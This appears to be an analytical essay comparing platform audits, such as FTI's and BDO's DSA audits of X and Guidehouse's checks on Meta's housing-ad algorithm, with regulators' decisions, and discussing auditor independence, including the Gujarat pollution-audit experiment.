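Unlike an auditor, the European Commission can enforce its judgments. Comparing its decisions with the audits also shows whether auditors noticed the breaches that the Commission later established. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission had issued three fines under the DSA by July 2026: €120 million against X, €200 million against the marketplace Temu and €550 million against AliExpress.

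X is the most informative case because two firms audited it in successive years, and the Commission then ruled on three of the duties that both audits were supposed to cover.

### FTI's audit of X

FTI's audit of X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), covers the year to 23 August 2024 and gives a negative overall opinion. Albert compared all 19 first-round reports and found that FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk.

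Article 34(2) of the Digital Services Act lists what a company must consider when it assesses its risks, including its recommender systems, its advertising, its use of data and deliberate manipulation of the service. FTI's audit found that X had not assessed each recommender system and had left manipulation out of its overall assessment. Article 35(1) requires effective measures against the risks, and FTI called X's measures ineffective, partly because X did not measure whether they worked.

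X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it, so FTI could not tell whether the assessment was poor or did not exist. The DSA requires companies to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for three years, so a missing document is itself a bad sign.

FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safety measure. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. For example, if X cuts a hateful post's views from 100,000 to 20,000, the policy prevents 80,000 views compared with doing nothing, but allows 20,000 compared with removing the post. FTI expected X to assess both effects, and X had not done so.

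These findings concern what X failed to analyse. They don't show how many people saw harmful posts because of the policy, so even this unusually critical audit was mostly about procedure.

FTI's grades were also more lenient than its text. FTI reported that X had added the required option without profiling to its "Conversations" recommender system only "very recently", too late for a substantive test. X had therefore lacked the option for much of the audited year, yet FTI's conclusion on Article 38 was "positive with comments". FTI states in its summary that X does not preserve the documents behind its risk assessments for three years, but gives "no conclusion" on that duty in its table.

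### X's response and BDO's audit

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the scope of the duties was uncertain and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. That worry is reasonable for an expensive redesign, but it is a weak reason not to measure whether existing safety measures work, because it is hard to imagine the Commission penalising X for measuring this.

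X then hired another accounting firm, BDO. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating the same duty. Albert argues that X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to stay silent. The order of events fits that explanation but does not prove X's motive.

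BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and counts 75 requirements. BDO reached a "positive" or "positive with comments" conclusion on 51 and no conclusion on the ten that the Commission was investigating. For the other 14, X reported that no relevant case had arisen, so BDO examined only the design of X's processes. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Some users probably did so during those ten months, but X may have suspended them under its own rules instead.

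BDO said it gave no opinion on the ten duties because it had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons for the Commission's case. But the Commission had sent X detailed preliminary findings on three of the articles on 12 July 2024, more than a year before BDO finished. BDO had a right to see X's copy, perhaps with confidential parts removed, and does not explain why that copy would not have been enough.

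X's third audit has to cover the period from 1 July 2025, where BDO's audit stopped. Scott and Jahangir reported that companies were still publishing audits from that round in December 2026. X received the Commission's final decision in December 2025, so an auditor examining that period could hardly claim not to know the Commission's reasoning on the three articles it ruled on.

### Why the two audits differ

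| | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 12 months | Just over 10 months |
| Auditing standard | Guidelines of ISACA, an association of IT auditors | ISAE 3000 |
| The ten duties BDO left out | Three negative, three positive with comments, three positive, one without a conclusion | No conclusions |
| Explaining what matters most in recommendations (Article 27(2)) | Negative | Positive or positive with comments |
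| Protecting minors (Article 28(1)) | Negative | Positive or positive with comments |
| Reason for the negative overall opinion | Breaches | Ten missing conclusions |

The gap on these duties comes from the auditors. The Commission had opened its case in December 2023, before FTI started work, but FTI still reached conclusions on nine of the ten duties. It reached none on whether X handles reports of illegal content promptly and fairly, because it lacked sufficient evidence.

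The changes on Articles 27(2) and 28(1) are harder to explain. X may have improved its explanations and its protection of minors between the two audits. BDO may also have applied a lower standard, since its report makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks. FTI also interpreted reasonable assurance loosely, as a level of comfort short of a guarantee but adequate "given the likely benefits achieved". Separating the auditor's influence from X's own changes would require two firms to audit the same period independently.

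### The Commission's decision on X

In its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission found that X had broken three articles. FTI had reached a negative conclusion on one and favourable conclusions on the other two.

The Commission and FTI both reached negative conclusions about X's compliance with Article 25(1), which bans deceptive design, but for different reasons. The Commission objected to X's "verified" checkmarks, which it said misused a symbol that users had learned to trust. In its summary, FTI said that X had no established process for finding manipulative designs. A company that followed FTI's advice to set up such a process might still have kept the checkmarks.

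On Article 39, FTI had much of the evidence the Commission used but drew a milder conclusion. The article requires a public, searchable repository of advertisements that researchers can also query automatically through an application programming interface (API). FTI got an error message when it tried the API, and it found the search tool's output "overly challenging for the average user". It still graded compliance with the duty to provide the repository "positive with comments". The Commission quoted both observations and wrote that the failed API test alone pointed to a breach. X blamed a bug, which it said it had fixed on 13 July 2024, the day after the preliminary findings. Even if so, the fault occurred during the year FTI audited.

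FTI and the Commission also interpreted the law differently. X's tool could search for only one advertiser in one EU country at a time. FTI recommended adding searches across several countries, while the Commission held that a tool this limited did not allow the "multicriteria queries" that Article 39 requires.

FTI seems to have entirely missed another fault. It concluded that the repository contained everything the law requires. A researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF had collected advertisements shown to 151 volunteers in France between September 2023 and April 2024. The researcher searched the repository for a random 250 of them and found only 58%. X objected that the study dated from the first months of the law, but FTI's audit covered those months.

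An auditor could have noticed this with a small sample. If 42% of advertisements are missing, a random sample of five has a 93% chance of including at least one of the missing ones (1 − 0.58^5). The sample must come from the advertisements that users saw, so FTI could have asked X for its delivery logs.

The third breach concerned Article 40(12), which gives researchers access to public data. The Commission criticised X for reading the eligibility rules too narrowly, setting low data quotas and prohibiting researchers from collecting public posts automatically. FTI's conclusion was "positive". Its summary discusses the separate scheme for vetted researchers, which nobody had yet used, but not the applications that X had rejected.

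### Other fines and preliminary findings

Before fining a company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, which the company can contest. The table compares the fines and the main preliminary findings with the audits. The audit conclusions come from the first round, except for X's.

| Case | Stage | Articles | Auditor's conclusion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, "verified" checkmarks | Fine, December 2025 | 25(1) | FTI: negative. BDO: none | FTI agreed, BDO abstained |
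| X, advertising repository | Same fine | 39 | FTI: positive, partly with comments. BDO: none | FTI differed, BDO abstained |
| X, data for researchers | Same fine | 40(12) | FTI: positive. BDO: none | FTI differed, BDO abstained |
| Temu, illegal products | Fine, May 2026 | 34 | No report published by December 2025 | Nothing to compare |
| AliExpress, illegal products | Fine, July 2026 | 34, 35 | KPMG: none | Abstained |
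| Facebook and Instagram, reports and complaints | Preliminary findings, October 2025; settled November 2026 | 16, 20 | EY on Facebook: none | Abstained |
| Facebook and Instagram, children under 13 | Preliminary findings, April 2026 | 28, 35 | EY on Facebook: none | Abstained |
| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | Preliminary findings, July 2026 | 34 | EY: none | Abstained |
| Facebook and Instagram, scam advertisements | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 34, 35 | EY: none | Abstained |
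| TikTok, "rabbit hole effect" of the feed | Demand for changes, November 2026 | 34, 35 | KPMG: none | Abstained |

Every auditor in the table except FTI abstained. An abstention can't be wrong, but it gives readers no information beyond the Commission's announcement of an investigation.

KPMG's audit gave no verdict on whether AliExpress's risk assessment was adequate, so readers of the audit did not learn of a failing for which the European Commission fined the company. The Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) says AliExpress failed to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. Traders could get around one of its systems and list products that AliExpress later removed as counterfeit, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026), and the breaches lasted until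 at least June 2025.

Temu's fine was also for poor risk assessment. The Commission's announcement, copied on Kurzy.cz as *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, calls risk assessment one of the law's cornerstones. According to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026), Temu does not appear in the second round of audits.

Some of the alleged faults at Meta were visible in its user interface. Reporting illegal content used to take 11 to 20 clicks, and Meta has now promised a form that users can reach within two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). EY could have counted the clicks without the Commission's files, reported the number, and explained why it was leaving the legal conclusion open.

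The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risk of scam advertisements remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. It accuses Meta of failing to learn from experience, for example by not adopting adequate measures against fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk. An auditor could also have noticed this pattern by comparing each assessment with the previous one, and could have asked why Meta's measures had not reduced the risk.

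The comparison is less exact for the other findings. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) concerns features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns children under 13. Both findings may rest partly on conduct after the first audits ended. On 6 November 2026, the Commission told TikTok to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and that decision may also rest partly on later conduct.

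### How much the comparison can prove

The table contains only three cases in which an auditor took a position that a final decision then addressed, and FTI agreed with the Commission in one of them. If these were independent random cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement would run from about 1% to 91%. But all three come from one audit of one company, so they provide very little evidence about auditors in general.

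The Commission also chooses which cases to open, and it picks duties that it suspects a company of breaking. Its decisions can therefore reveal breaches that auditors missed, but they rarely show that an auditor was too harsh. If an auditor wrongly failed a platform on duties that the Commission never investigated, those mistakes would not appear in the table. The table also leaves out the many correct positive conclusions on duties where nobody has challenged the platform's compliance.

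Agreement between an auditor and the Commission is weaker evidence than it looks, because each can influence the other. The Commission sent X its preliminary findings while FTI was still working on the audit. FTI may have taken them into account in reaching its negative conclusion on Article 25(1), although it evidently did not follow them on the other two articles. The Commission later used FTI's observations as evidence for its decision.

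An auditor can disagree with a regulator without having been careless. X complained that the Commission had issued no guidelines on how to build an advertising repository. The Commission replied, correctly, that the law applied without them, but FTI had to interpret "multicriteria queries" with little help. The Commission also changed its mind on one point. In July 2024 it faulted X because users could not search for influencers' commercial posts in the same way as advertisements, but by December 2025 it had decided that the law did not require this. An auditor who had accepted the missing search option in 2024 would have appeared wrong for more than a year, until the Commission changed its position.

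That excuse does not cover the API. Article 39 expressly requires one, and FTI could not get it to work.

The courts may still overturn the Commission's decisions. X is challenging its fine, and AliExpress plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). Other cases ended without a decision on whether the platform had broken the law. Meta settled one by making binding promises on reports and complaints. TikTok settled another, about its advertising repository, by agreeing to show complete advertisements and update the repository within 24 hours, as eucrim reports.

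### What the Commission says about audits

X cited its auditor's favourable conclusion on Article 39 in its defence. The European Commission replied that audits are meant to inform its supervision and enforcement, but that it need not "accept at face-value the outcome of such an audit".

The Commission ignored FTI's grade on the repository but relied on the details of its findings, including the failed API test and the criticism of the search tool. This suggests that auditors should describe each test and its result precisely even when they are unsure how to grade it. BDO's report contained nothing comparable on the repository, and the Commission only noted in a footnote that the report had no conclusions on duties under investigation. The Commission did not say there whether BDO had been entitled to leave them out.

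In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the repository and researchers' access to data. An independent external audit will examine the changes, and X must send the results to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with the Digital Services Act*. X must carry out any recommendations from this audit in full, Eunews (2026) reports, whereas it could reject FTI's recommendations by giving reasons.

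## Earlier mandated reviews of platforms

Unlike the DSA's yearly audits, the audit of X's repairs follows from a regulator's decision about one company. US authorities have used such reviews since the early 2010s. Three of the cases in this section concern Meta, which arranged one of the reviews voluntarily, and one concerns TikTok.

### PwC and the Cambridge Analytica data

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order, finalised in 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do this. In its 2017 report, PwC concluded that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a US privacy group that obtained a copy through a freedom of information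 request.

PwC's opinion covered the two years to 11 February 2017, as CPO Magazine notes. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users. EPIC dates this collection to 2014 to 2016, so it overlapped with the periods covered by both the 2015 and 2017 assessments.

Courthouse News reported that the FTC released a heavily redacted version of the 53-page report, so outsiders can't see exactly what PwC tested. The order left Facebook to design its own controls, and the assessor judged whether they suited the company and worked.

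At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends. About 270,000 people installed a quiz app by the academic Aleksandr Kogan, which collected their friends' data. Facebook's systems were designed to allow this, so a test of them might have found nothing wrong. Kogan then broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica. This happened outside the company, so a test of internal controls would not cover it. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, in the middle of PwC's two-year assessment period, but an assessor who relied on management's account would have learned of it only if management mentioned it.

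PwC could still have looked for the danger. The order forbade Facebook to misrepresent the steps it took to verify other companies' privacy protections, so its supervision of apps was clearly relevant. A small random sample of apps would probably have missed Kogan's. Ranking apps by the number of people whose data they collected per installation would have worked better, because Kogan's collected data on roughly 320.

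In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new order on Facebook, which a court approved in 2020. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove an assessor it considers unsuitable. Facebook must report any compromise of 500 or more users' data to both the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering it. App developers must justify their need for data and certify that they follow the rules, or lose access.

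These changes address most of the weaknesses that the Cambridge Analytica case exposed, and the new assessments were more critical of the company. When the FTC proposed further restrictions in 2023, it cited gaps that the new assessor had found in the privacy programme. But the 2019 order did not require Facebook to publish the assessments, so users still depend on the FTC to tell them about such gaps.

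### EY and Meta's enforcement figures

In August 2020, Meta promised an independent audit of the figures it publishes each quarter on how much content breaks its rules and what it does about it (Sarang, 2020, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*). No regulator ordered the audit, and Meta chose the auditor, EY, itself. EY did its testing from October 2021 to March 2022, according to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), so the work began at the start of the quarter under review.

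EY's opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). EY gave reasonable assurance that Meta had suitable controls over the preparation of the figures on 31 December 2021, judged against a general framework that companies also use for financial reporting. It gave the same level of assurance that Meta had calculated the figures for the last quarter of 2021 according to Meta's own definitions.

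Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* reports that EY had full access to the necessary data and documents, and to dozens of employees, including engineers and data scientists. EY could also test a useful control, since Meta calculated its figures at least twice, using separate programs, and compared the results.

The hate speech figures for Facebook show the limits of such an opinion. Meta reported that it had acted on 17.4 million items and had found 95.9% of them before users reported them. The percentage covers only items Meta acted on, so it does not measure how much of the hate speech on Facebook Meta catches. If Meta removed 100 hateful posts, found 96 of them before users reported them, and left another 900 online, the figure would still be 96%.

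Prevalence, the estimated share of content views that broke the rules, also covers content that Meta missed. To estimate it, Meta samples content views and has people label the content. At least two people review each item, and a third decides if they disagree. For hate speech on Facebook, the estimated prevalence was 0.02% to 0.03%.

EY expressly gave no assurance on whether Meta identified or labelled content correctly. For example, if reviewers labelled 250 of a million sampled views as hate speech but a stricter reading of Meta's rules gave 500, the stricter reading would double prevalence from 0.025% to 0.05%. EY could still be right that Meta had calculated its figure properly. The sample also left out some languages and some parts of the apps, although the parts it covered accounted for more than 90% of views.

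EY also did not have to explain surprising results. Facebook restored 54.1 million items that it had treated as spam, although users had filed appeals over only 21,600. Perhaps Meta reversed a large mistake on its own initiative. EY's work makes the number more credible, but finding out what went wrong with the spam filter would require a different review.

Meta says the criteria for its figures are in an appendix, but EY gives no opinion on the only appendix in the report. That appendix explains how Meta counts posts and measures prevalence, so readers have to take Meta's word that the explanation is accurate.

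Meta published the full opinion, including these exclusions, so readers can see how narrow it is. EY later audited Facebook and Instagram under the DSA and had to judge compliance with legal duties as well as figures.

### Measuring who sees a housing advertisement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta for housing discrimination and settled the case within days. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, Meta paid the legal maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing ads, and built a new algorithm called the Variance Reduction System.

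The system deals with a problem that remains even when advertisers don't target anyone unfairly. A landlord may ask Meta to show an ad to all adults in a city, but Meta's algorithms then decide which of them see it. If the algorithms predict that white users are more likely to click, white users may see the ad more often.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, explain how the system corrects this. It first estimates the make-up of the eligible audience, the people who fit the advertiser's choices and have recently used Meta's apps. People who see more ads count for more. While the ad is running, the system repeatedly measures who has actually seen it and calculates a "variance" (not the usual statistical meaning of the word):

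variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of impressions|

An impression is one showing of the ad to one person. Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, but the ad's impressions are split 70%, 10%, 12% and 8% among the same groups. The differences are 10, 5, 3 and 2 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions to other groups to match the eligible audience.

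The system does this by changing bids. Each time Meta can show somebody an ad, it holds an auction. It scores each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a response and adding a quality score. With a bid of 10, a 2% chance and a quality score of 0.1, the landlord's ad scores 0.3 and loses to a rival that scores 0.35. If the system raises the bid to 15, the ad scores 0.4 and wins. A machine-learning model chooses whether to raise or lower a bid without receiving the viewer's sex or race as an input.

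Users state their sex in their profiles. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, using US census data, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

### Guidehouse's repeated checks

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the share of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10%, and the smaller share that had to stay within 5%. A court adopted these targets in January 2023, and they rose during the year. Meta had to report its results every four months to Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, and that the Justice Department accepted.

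The table combines the results of Guidehouse's 2023 and 2024 *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports. It covers ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Variance limit | Target for January–April 2023 | Result | Target for May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% of ads | 87.6% | 90.2% of ads | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
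| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the slightly higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Guidehouse published each of these two reports about two months after the period it covered ended, and confirmed compliance in the three reports between them.

The numerical limits made this routine possible because they applied to the algorithm's results. Meta could retrain its models or rewrite the code at any time, and Guidehouse could still apply the same formula to the ads that had run, without needing to understand each version of the algorithm.

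Guidehouse recalculated the variance from impression counts that Meta supplied for each ad and demographic group. Its answers matched Meta's exactly, which confirms Meta's arithmetic, but the check did not test whether the counts were accurate.

Guidehouse partly made up for this by inventing users and ads, running them through its own version of the calculation and comparing the answers with Meta's. The tests showed that the privacy noise generally made Meta's results look worse, so the noise was unlikely to be hiding a failure.

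The results on the invented data also depended heavily on how race was estimated. Meta assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%. With that threshold and no privacy noise, 96.0% of the invented ads were within the 10% limit. When Guidehouse raised the threshold to 60%, only 59.5% were. Guidehouse accepted 50% for the fair reason that researchers and regulators commonly use it, and real ads may be less sensitive to the threshold than invented ones. Still, Meta beat its first target for race by only 5.9 points, so a different but defensible method might have changed the verdict.

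The reviews improved with repetition. Guidehouse made three observations in its first report and six in its fifth. One later observation was that Meta's samples of the eligible audience were sometimes too small. Guidehouse calculated the largest effect this could have had and found that Meta would still have passed.

### What the housing limits left out

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying pairs of ads that were identical except that one carried the label "housing", which switches the system on. In all 18 pairs used to study race, the variance by race was above 10% for the ad without the label and below 10% for the ad with it. The team had to estimate the eligible audience from the same ads that the system had adjusted, which is somewhat circular, but the results support Guidehouse's conclusion that the system reduces variance.

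Imana and colleagues also measured effects that the settlement did not cover. Across 36 pairs of ads, switching the system on reduced the number of people who saw an ad by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%. These effects may differ in larger campaigns, because each ad cost only $20 and the two ads in a pair went to different groups of people so that they would not compete. Guidehouse received no information on costs and could not have noticed either effect.

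The formula counts impressions instead of people. Suppose the eligible audience is half male and half female. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. Meta could also reduce the variance by showing an ad less often to the favoured group, without showing it more often to anyone else.

The targets also count every ad equally. In the final stage, about a fifth of ads could exceed the 10% limit for race by any amount. Imana and colleagues used 2024 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads and calculated that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. Meta could therefore have met the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers don't show that Meta did this. Guidehouse could check, because it receives the number of impressions for each ad.

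The Justice Department's lawsuit alleged discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the settlement's limits cover only sex and estimated race. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the limits miss discrimination against combinations of groups. An ad could reach the right share of women and the right share of Black users while reaching hardly any Black women.

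Meta extended the system to employment and credit ads in October 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The agreed targets did not apply to those ads. When Imana and colleagues ran an ad for a hair product under the housing label, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. Under the employment and credit labels the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without the system. The test used only one ad, repeated on three audiences, but it suggests that the system worked best for housing ads, where Meta had to prove its effect.

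In May 2026, *Into the Unknown* (Imana et al., 2026) still described the system as operating. The U.S. Department of Justice had announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, and the agreed terms do not require Meta to keep reporting after that.

### Oracle and TikTok's source code

US lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's algorithm to influence what Americans see. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the US business or face a ban. ByteDance had already proposed that the US technology company Oracle inspect the code, and Fortune (2026) noted that the eventual deal closely resembled that plan.

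In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's US operations. Oracle and two other investors own 15% each, and ByteDance kept nearly 20%, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture. According to the announcement, which the investor Silver Lake reproduces, the venture will retrain the algorithm on US users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. The venture also continually reviews the source code with Oracle's help.

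Oracle probably has deeper access than any other examiner in this section, since it can read the code and runs the servers that hold the algorithm. But it is not an independent auditor, because it owns part of the company and sells it cloud services. Either tie would disqualify it under the independence rules for financial auditors. The announcement promises audits by outside experts, but these cover data privacy and cybersecurity, not what the algorithm recommends.

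The amount of code is another difficulty. In a letter to the venture's chief executive, US Senator Markey (2026) cites a Justice Department official's 2024 court statement that TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code. Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. Finishing in that time would mean reviewing about 1.8 million lines a day, so most of the review would have to be automated. Engineers would also keep changing the code during the review.

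Oracle also lacks a published criterion. The same official argued that reviewers could not tell from the code whether TikTok would use a feature for commercial or malicious purposes. For example, the code that lowers the ranking of videos about protests could be identical whether TikTok wanted to please advertisers or a government. A criterion based on results might be easier to apply. For instance, the venture could limit how much less often TikTok recommends videos critical of China than comparable videos on other subjects.

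Retraining may remove some biases the model learned from earlier data, but it would not remove a rule engineers wrote into the surrounding code. Markey asks whether the venture will retrain the whole system or only parts of it. The letter also describes how ByteDance could hide a harmful change in an urgent security update. The venture would then have to choose between installing the update quickly and reviewing it thoroughly.

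Markey complained in May 2026 that the venture had disclosed little about either safeguard in its first four months, and requested answers and a copy of the licence by 18 June. Tech Policy Press has argued for giving independent researchers access to check for manipulation themselves. Until the venture publishes a criterion and some results, Oracle's review can't give the public what auditors call assurance, however carefully Oracle does the work.

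### Criteria, scope and publication

| Examiner | Who required the review | Criterion | Access | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | The FTC | Controls that Facebook designed | Internal, with details redacted | A redacted report, after the scandal |
| EY | Nobody | Meta's definitions and a general framework for controls | Data, documents and staff | The full opinion and the figures |
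| Guidehouse | The Justice Department and Meta, in a settlement | Numerical limits that both sides agreed | Totals for each ad | Detailed reports with results |
| Oracle | The parties to the TikTok deal | None published | Source code and servers | An announcement |

Deeper access did not lead to more useful public conclusions in these cases. Guidehouse saw much less of the platform it reviewed than Oracle does, but only Guidehouse publicly reported whether an algorithm had produced the required result. It could do so because it had a criterion that Meta could fail and had not written alone. This pattern is only suggestive, since there are just four cases and three involve the same company.

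When a criterion is precise, the company also knows exactly what it can neglect. Meta had to balance ad impressions, but nobody checked how this affected the number of people reached. The DSA's broad duties avoid that problem but give auditors no number to test. Regulators could combine the two approaches by setting limits for the harms they can measure and still requiring auditors to look for others.

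The housing limits were easier to improve because the formula, the targets and the list of data that Guidehouse received were public. Imana and colleagues could work out what the reviews would miss and buy ads to test it. Nobody could do the same for PwC's assessment while it was confidential. Some of the gaps they found would be easy to close. Guidehouse's data already have a row for every ad, and Meta could add one column for the number of people in each group who saw the ad and another for what the advertiser paid.

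## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Meta paid for Guidehouse's reviews, but needed the US Justice Department to approve the firm first. Under the DSA, a platform picks and pays its auditor without such approval, and can hire a different firm the next year. Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* points out that lawmakers could have asked an independent body to identify competent auditors, but left that task to the audited companies.

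When a platform chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient even without bribes or threats. Suppose an audit firm earns €1 million a year from a platform and expects to keep the work for nine more years. If a harsh opinion raises its chance of losing the client by ten percentage points, the opinion costs the firm €900,000 in expected fees. A lenient opinion can also lose the firm money if a scandal follows, but that loss is less certain and usually comes later.

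### The independence rules and their gaps

Article 37(3) of the DSA requires auditors to be free of conflicts of interest and adds three specific rules.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No non-audit services on the matters audited for 12 months before the audit, and a promise of none for 12 months after it | An auditor checking a system that it recently helped to build | Consulting work once the 12 months are over, and unrelated work such as tax advice |
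| No more than ten consecutive years of DSA audits for the same company | A permanent relationship | A decade of repeat business, after which the company picks the successor |
| No fee that depends on the result | A bonus for a positive opinion | Next year's contract, which can depend on the result |

The whole €900,000 in the example comes from future fees, so the ban on result-based fees doesn't affect it. The ten-year limit still lets a firm that began auditing a platform in 2023 stay until about 2033.

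The European Commission interprets "non-audit services" broadly, to include training, software development and even a one-off test of the company's moderation system for internal purposes. But it adds that the rule should not exclude firms that have audited the company's accounts. Terzis and colleagues say this sentence was not in the draft, and they read it as an invitation to the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). A firm that also audits the company's accounts risks losing that work as well as its DSA fee if it gives a harsh opinion.

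The platform itself has to check that its auditor is independent. *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, a response to the draft rules by the German think tank SNV, asked for more clarity on how platforms should judge this. Subcontractors are a particular problem because, as Terzis and colleagues note, the platform learns about them mainly through the lead auditor, and a subcontractor who wants more work has reason to please both the auditor and the platform.

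### A market of a few firms

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, by Albert's count. The other two were FTI's audit of X and Holistic AI's audit of Wikipedia. The market for auditing large companies' accounts is just as concentrated. In Britain, the Big Four's share of audits in the FTSE 350 share index was close to 100% for many years, according to *Depiction of Four-ever?*, an article by the economic consultancy Oxera.

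Broughton Micova and Calef (2023), in *Feedback on draft EU Delegated Regulation Ares (2023) 3171302*, expected few firms to enter the market for DSA audits, because an auditor has to pay for varied expertise before it can take on a client. They also warned that firms competing in several markets at once have more to gain from colluding. They based these predictions on economic theory, before the first audits.

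The independence rules narrow the choice further. If one of the Big Four advises a platform on complying with the DSA and another helped to build its moderation system, only the other two Big Four firms can audit it. If the platform then falls out with one of them, it has only one other firm of that size to turn to.

So far most platforms have kept their auditors, even after a negative opinion. In the first round, 16 of the 19 services received a negative overall opinion. Only X and AliExpress changed firms for the second, so at least 14 services kept an auditor that had given them a negative opinion. However, a single failed duty can produce such an opinion, so many of them may not have troubled the companies much. FTI, the only firm to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk, did lose its client.

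### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Starting in 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban a firm that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking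 all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system and left 240 in the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose, and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.

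In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 7% of the auditors' readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were above the legal limit, but when the colleges re-measured, 59% were. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

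Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower under the new one. This suggests that the new system changed how firms reported, rather than just attracting more honest volunteers.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate by almost half.

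The dirtiest plants made the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Honest reports mattered most to these plants because the regulator punished large violations far more often than small ones. In over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power. It did so in less than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% above the limit.

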